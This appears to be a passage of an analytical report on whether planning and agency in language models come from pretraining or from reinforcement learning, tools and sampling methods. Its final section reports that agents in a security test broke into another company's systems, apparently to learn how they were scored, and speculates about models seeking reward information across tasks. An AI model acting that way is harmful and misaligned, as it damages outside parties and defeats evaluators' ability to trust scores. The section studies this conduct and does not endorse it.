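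Without written reasoning, none of the models with up to 32 billion parameters had even a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If errors were independent, a model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller ones could already do a single step. Scale therefore helps models carry out a plan as well as know what to do.

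The models also got less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but mistakes in the record made even these models less accurate.

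Text prediction should produce this effect, because a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another. On the simulator view, the record prompts the model to portray a careless worker. The same effect may have harmed the loops of 2023, which kept showing models their own earlier output. It is also a reason to doubt that better prediction alone would make a bigger base model reliable on long tasks. The reasoning-trained models that Sinha and colleagues tested didn't show the effect, perhaps because their training had rewarded correct answers or because they worked out each turn afresh.

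The experiment didn't test base models, and adding numbers is very different from running a project. But it shows that failure on a long task isn't by itself evidence that a model can't plan.

### Horizons without written reasoning

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many numbers they could add in a single answer with 80% accuracy. Large chat models that had to answer immediately, including DeepSeek-V3, could add no more than about six. Asking such models to write out their working helped considerably. Writing lets a model store an intermediate result and use it in the next step. DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained to reason, added over 100 numbers, and GPT-5, trained the same way, added more than 2,100.

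In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what models can do when prevented from writing out their reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated each model's time horizon by METR's method.

Ward and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5, without writing out its reasoning, could answer questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% range 167 to 691 days), compared with every 182 days for software agents that could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. They had no human times for many questions and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 instead, but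 they got a similar doubling time from the questions with measured times alone.

The three-minute figure is relevant to the idea that a model might develop long-term plans internally while it predicts text. It suggests that even leading models can do only short pieces of work without writing anything down, although Ward and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound. The figure doesn't measure what pretraining alone provides, because GPT-5.5 has had a great deal of further training and a base model can write out its reasoning when prompted.

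### What pretraining has been shown to supply

The evidence from base models is strongest for short look-ahead. They compute some things early for use in later tokens, and they shape a line of verse to reach a chosen sound. Pretraining also seems to supply broad knowledge of what plans look like. The main evidence is that chat models did much better on Blocksworld with its usual names than with the names changed. Most of what they knew about blocks probably came from pretraining, which covers far more text than chat training does.

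None of these experiments shows a base model comparing several long courses of action, recovering from its mistakes over a long task, or sticking to a goal that the text doesn't keep repeating. They also don't show that base models can't do these things. GPT-3 dates from 2020, had to produce a plan after a single example without writing out intermediate steps, and may have been imitating a poor planner. Larger and newer base models might do much better, but outsiders can't easily test this because the companies with the strongest models generally release only versions with further training.

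A developer could test how much planning ability comes from pretraining by comparing the scores of a large, recent base model and the reasoning model built from it on new puzzles with random names. The base model's prompt would include several solved puzzles with the working written out. If the scores were close, pretraining would account for most of the planning ability. The pretraining text would have to exclude anything written by reasoning models, because a base model could otherwise learn by imitation what those models had learned from reinforcement learning.

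## What reinforcement learning and tools added

The looping programs of 2023 could write a sensible list of tasks but soon lost track of it. By 2026, models of the same general design could work for hours on a software project. To achieve this, developers had models write out their reasoning, rewarded answers that a program could check, gave the models tools, and then rewarded success on long tasks that required those tools.

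### Written reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made large models much better at multi-step problems. These models were still imitating published explanations, which often leave out failed attempts and checks.

Reinforcement learning let models learn by trial and error which kinds of reasoning worked. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1-preview in 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model without worked examples of reasoning.

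The base model had 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with an instruction to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct results, with a further reward for keeping to the format. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

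A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

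R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first reported. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It suddenly started writing "wait" more often while rechecking its steps. Its score also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length about four fifths of the way through training.

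The run produced about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled about 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the number used in pretraining. This suggests that most of R1-Zero's mathematical knowledge came from pretraining. DeepSeek likewise credits the "substantial potential" of pretrained models.

However, the base model had also learned from AI-generated text. DeepSeek says it added none deliberately, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore can't show what reinforcement learning would bring out of a model trained only on human writing.

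### Tools and long tasks

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed most of this in its finished model, R1, by adding worked examples and further training. R1 reasoned well but was still limited as an agent. It couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check.

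Some questions are hard to answer without tools, however well a model reasons. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know who directed the film has to look up the name before it can search for the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts won't help.

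Developers can train tool use much as they train reasoning. The model works in a scaffold until it gives a final answer, and the reward then applies to everything it wrote along the way. OpenAI trained o3, which it released in April 2025, to decide when to use tools as well as how. The next month it released a coding agent it had trained on real programming tasks, in which the agent ran tests and revised its code until the tests passed.

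Longer tasks make this training harder. A model may take 200 actions to fix a bug and get a single score at the end, which doesn't show which actions helped. But over many attempts, useful actions appear more often in the successful ones, so the model can learn habits that are rarely visible in finished work, such as rereading an error message or abandoning a failing approach.

### Pass@k and the limits of base models

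Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out what pretraining left in the model. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

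*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of problems solved with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

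Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts, since many answers in mathematics are a single number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for 25 problems that a base model had solved only rarely. The model had produced at least one correct derivation for 24 of them. The base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

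Two later studies also found little new ability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19, none of them new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. When answers had to be short, most of the change in scores came from how often a model finished within the limit. With a longer limit, most of the gain came from getting the answer right more often. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% of these successes held up.

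Reliability matters more on long tasks than these results may suggest, because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. Even though the model can do every step, 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail, so pass@k can miss skills that a base model has.

### Similar gains without training

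If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power can change which first step is likelier. Suppose step A leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, while step B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. B is the likelier start, by 0.6 to 0.4. After raising each answer's probability to the fourth power, A's answer has a weight of 0.0256 and B's two answers have a combined weight of 0.0162, so A becomes the likelier start. Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so the software repeatedly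 rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep versions that the base model gives a higher probability.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, a base model specialised in mathematics scored 49.6%. The new sampling method raised this to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% from reinforcement learning. The method needed no training or grader, but the model had to write about nine times as many tokens. A much simpler change, making the model favour its most likely next tokens, raised the score to 69.0%. On this test, reducing randomness alone achieved about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning.

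In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the method did no better overall on harder AIME problems than always choosing the most likely token. They then let a small base model write its own answers, but replaced its first choice of token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about one token in 25 and raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly matching the trained model's 19.3%.

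Making the base model start with the word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain. That word contains no mathematics, so this part must come from abilities the model already had. The later replacements contributed more and may include abilities it lacked, but the base model could write most of a correct solution once it had help with a few choices.

### Longer training and agents

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that after prolonged training, a model solved problems on which the starting model failed however many times it tried. In a companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The training penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and NVIDIA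 periodically replaced that version with a newer one so the model could keep changing.

The largest gain was about 55 percentage points, on logic puzzles. The starting model had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so the experiment provides little evidence about base models. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains also shrank after thousands of steps.

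A larger model also gained on a narrower task. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write precise conditions for checking what a program does. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have caught up further with more attempts.

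Zhai and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions that each needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts per question, an agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the model it started from solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that, on these questions, learning from its own searches worked better than copying an expert's. A third model, which learned from expert demonstrations on the same training problems, solved 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this model missed and missed one that this model solved.

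### The starting model may decide the answer

Both sides could be right about different starting models. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes testing a model before reinforcement learning to see whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can do each part of the solution separately.

| Before training | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
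|---|---|
| Complete solutions sometimes appear | It makes them more frequent |
| The model can do every part, but complete solutions almost never appear | It may teach the model to combine the parts, if some attempts earn a reward |
| The model can't do some of the parts | It achieves little until other training supplies them |

Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Reinforcement learning did not improve models that could reliably do every part of a task but never produced a complete solution. It improved them substantially after a modest number of worked examples had made complete solutions possible.

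The advantage formula predicts this, because the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from problems at the limit of its ability, and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems instead. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), agrees that the result depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

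Qu's account is promising, but the direct evidence for it comes from small models and artificial tasks. If it applies to agents, long software tasks often belong in the middle row of the table. A base model may be able to write a function, read an error message and run a test, but may almost never combine hundreds of such actions successfully. Whether that combination counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses the word "creation" only for cases where search, interaction or new information changes what the model can try.

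### Did base models show early signs of agency?

In an online discussion in 2025, a sceptic argued that language models had shown early signs of reasoning before anyone trained them for it, but no comparable signs of agency. Asking a model to think step by step improved its scores almost immediately, while no similar prompt, such as telling a model to be obsessed with its goal, had made models much better agents. If text prediction taught agency, the sceptic would have expected it to appear by GPT-4, given how much had changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

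Another participant replied that prompting had never really brought out long reasoning either. Prompted models wrote short chains of steps rather than searching through possibilities over tens of thousands of tokens, noting dead ends and avoiding similar ones. That behaviour appeared only after reinforcement learning, but about 1,000 worked examples were then enough to bring it out in another model. Before those examples existed, a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Base models might likewise have a capacity for agency that prompting doesn't bring out, though the participant accepted that they might have learned it unusually poorly.

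The reply seems right that failing to find a good prompt is weak evidence. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so training on them must have relied heavily on what the model already knew. But the examples came from another model that had already learned to reason this way, and Yue and colleagues count such copying as a way of adding new reasoning patterns.

Today's agents don't settle the argument, because they have had far more than a thousand examples. A better test would be to give a large base model about 1,000 records of successful long projects and see whether it could complete unfamiliar ones. Good results would suggest that pretraining had supplied most of the ability.

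### Was this a separate breakthrough?

The main methods were old. Researchers described the basic way of adjusting a network toward rewarded actions in 1992, and DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo. R1-Zero had the same architecture as its base model. But the effect was large. R1-Zero's AIME score rose sharply, and progress across the industry sped up as reasoning models arrived in 2024.

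The old methods probably started to work so well partly because base models had become good enough to learn from them. If every question is equally hard and a model answers correctly 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. For a model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the training effort is wasted. A forecaster who saw only the weaker model's results could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

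Reinforcement learning was therefore a separate ingredient, but its success depended on scaling. It also didn't work fully from the start. R1 couldn't use tools, and developers built many more models before they got from short mathematics problems to projects lasting hours. This is consistent with the view that a missing ingredient caused a modest jump, followed by faster progress.

### Specialised tools or general agents

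The 2022 essay *Why I’m Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* expected little need for sophisticated, potentially dangerous agents in the near term. Companies would instead turn general models into smaller, specialised ones that were cheaper and easier to audit. These would help people work or automate particular tasks, and slow-moving industries would adopt them gradually. The essay did expect these services to gain autonomy over time.

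Branwen argued in 2016 that tools of this kind would lose to agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a company that lets its AI act can save time and wages. An agent can also find better answers because it can choose what to look up, what calculations to run and what experiments to try. The question about the film director is a simple example.

Readers of the 2022 essay made related objections. One noted that several laboratories were openly trying to build general AI and could raise money for it no matter how useful simpler models were. Another pointed to Gato, a DeepMind model that acted by outputting tokens and then received the results as new input. The essay's author accepted that people would push AI beyond what was directly useful, and thought the main disagreement was about timing.

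The leading companies built agents within three years. In early 2025, OpenAI released one that could operate a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which soon became a large business. These products support Branwen's prediction, especially in software, where automatic tests make it easier for people to let an AI act without checking every step themselves.

Companies also built specialised products, as the essay expected, but they could often do so by changing the software around a general model. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss assistants for shopping, medicine, flight operations and trading. General models have an advantage in such products because one improvement can benefit many of them. Smaller models remain useful too, and DeepSeek trained several on R1's answers. The essay was wrong to think that the market for specialised tools would keep companies from building general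 agents.

### What present agents lack

Agents still do much worse on work without a clear test of success. In Hong's November 2026 study of Epoch AI's own tasks, staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index.

Two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but METR found similar weaknesses on tasks that require judgement.

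These weaknesses are to be expected from training that depends on automatic checks. DeepSeek says that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model may learn to exploit a poor one. Developers can use another AI as the grader, but a grader that rates AI output above better human work would reinforce worse work. Agents may therefore need better ways of judging work before more reinforcement learning can make them good researchers or managers.

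### Do agents have goals of their own?

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, argues that current models' misbehaviour stays connected to the tasks people give them. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or ignore common-sense limits to finish a task. But it generally doesn't pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated long-term goal.

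Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, finds this encouraging because models can already carry out long plans. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that even a summary filled 125 pages. He accepts that hidden goals could appear in more capable models and that they will become harder to detect.

The same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. This fits Barak's description because the aim came from the task, but it shows that such behaviour can still do serious harm.

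The incident may also be evidence of a goal that lasts beyond one task. Reinforcement learning gives a model a score on every task, so finding out how the scoring works could help it throughout training. A model that learned to seek this information everywhere would carry that goal from task to task, even though on any single task it might look like part of the job. The incident doesn't show whether the model had such a goal or was responding to one particular test. Researchers could check by giving agents unrelated tasks with no score and seeing whether they still searched for one, even when the search interfered with the work.
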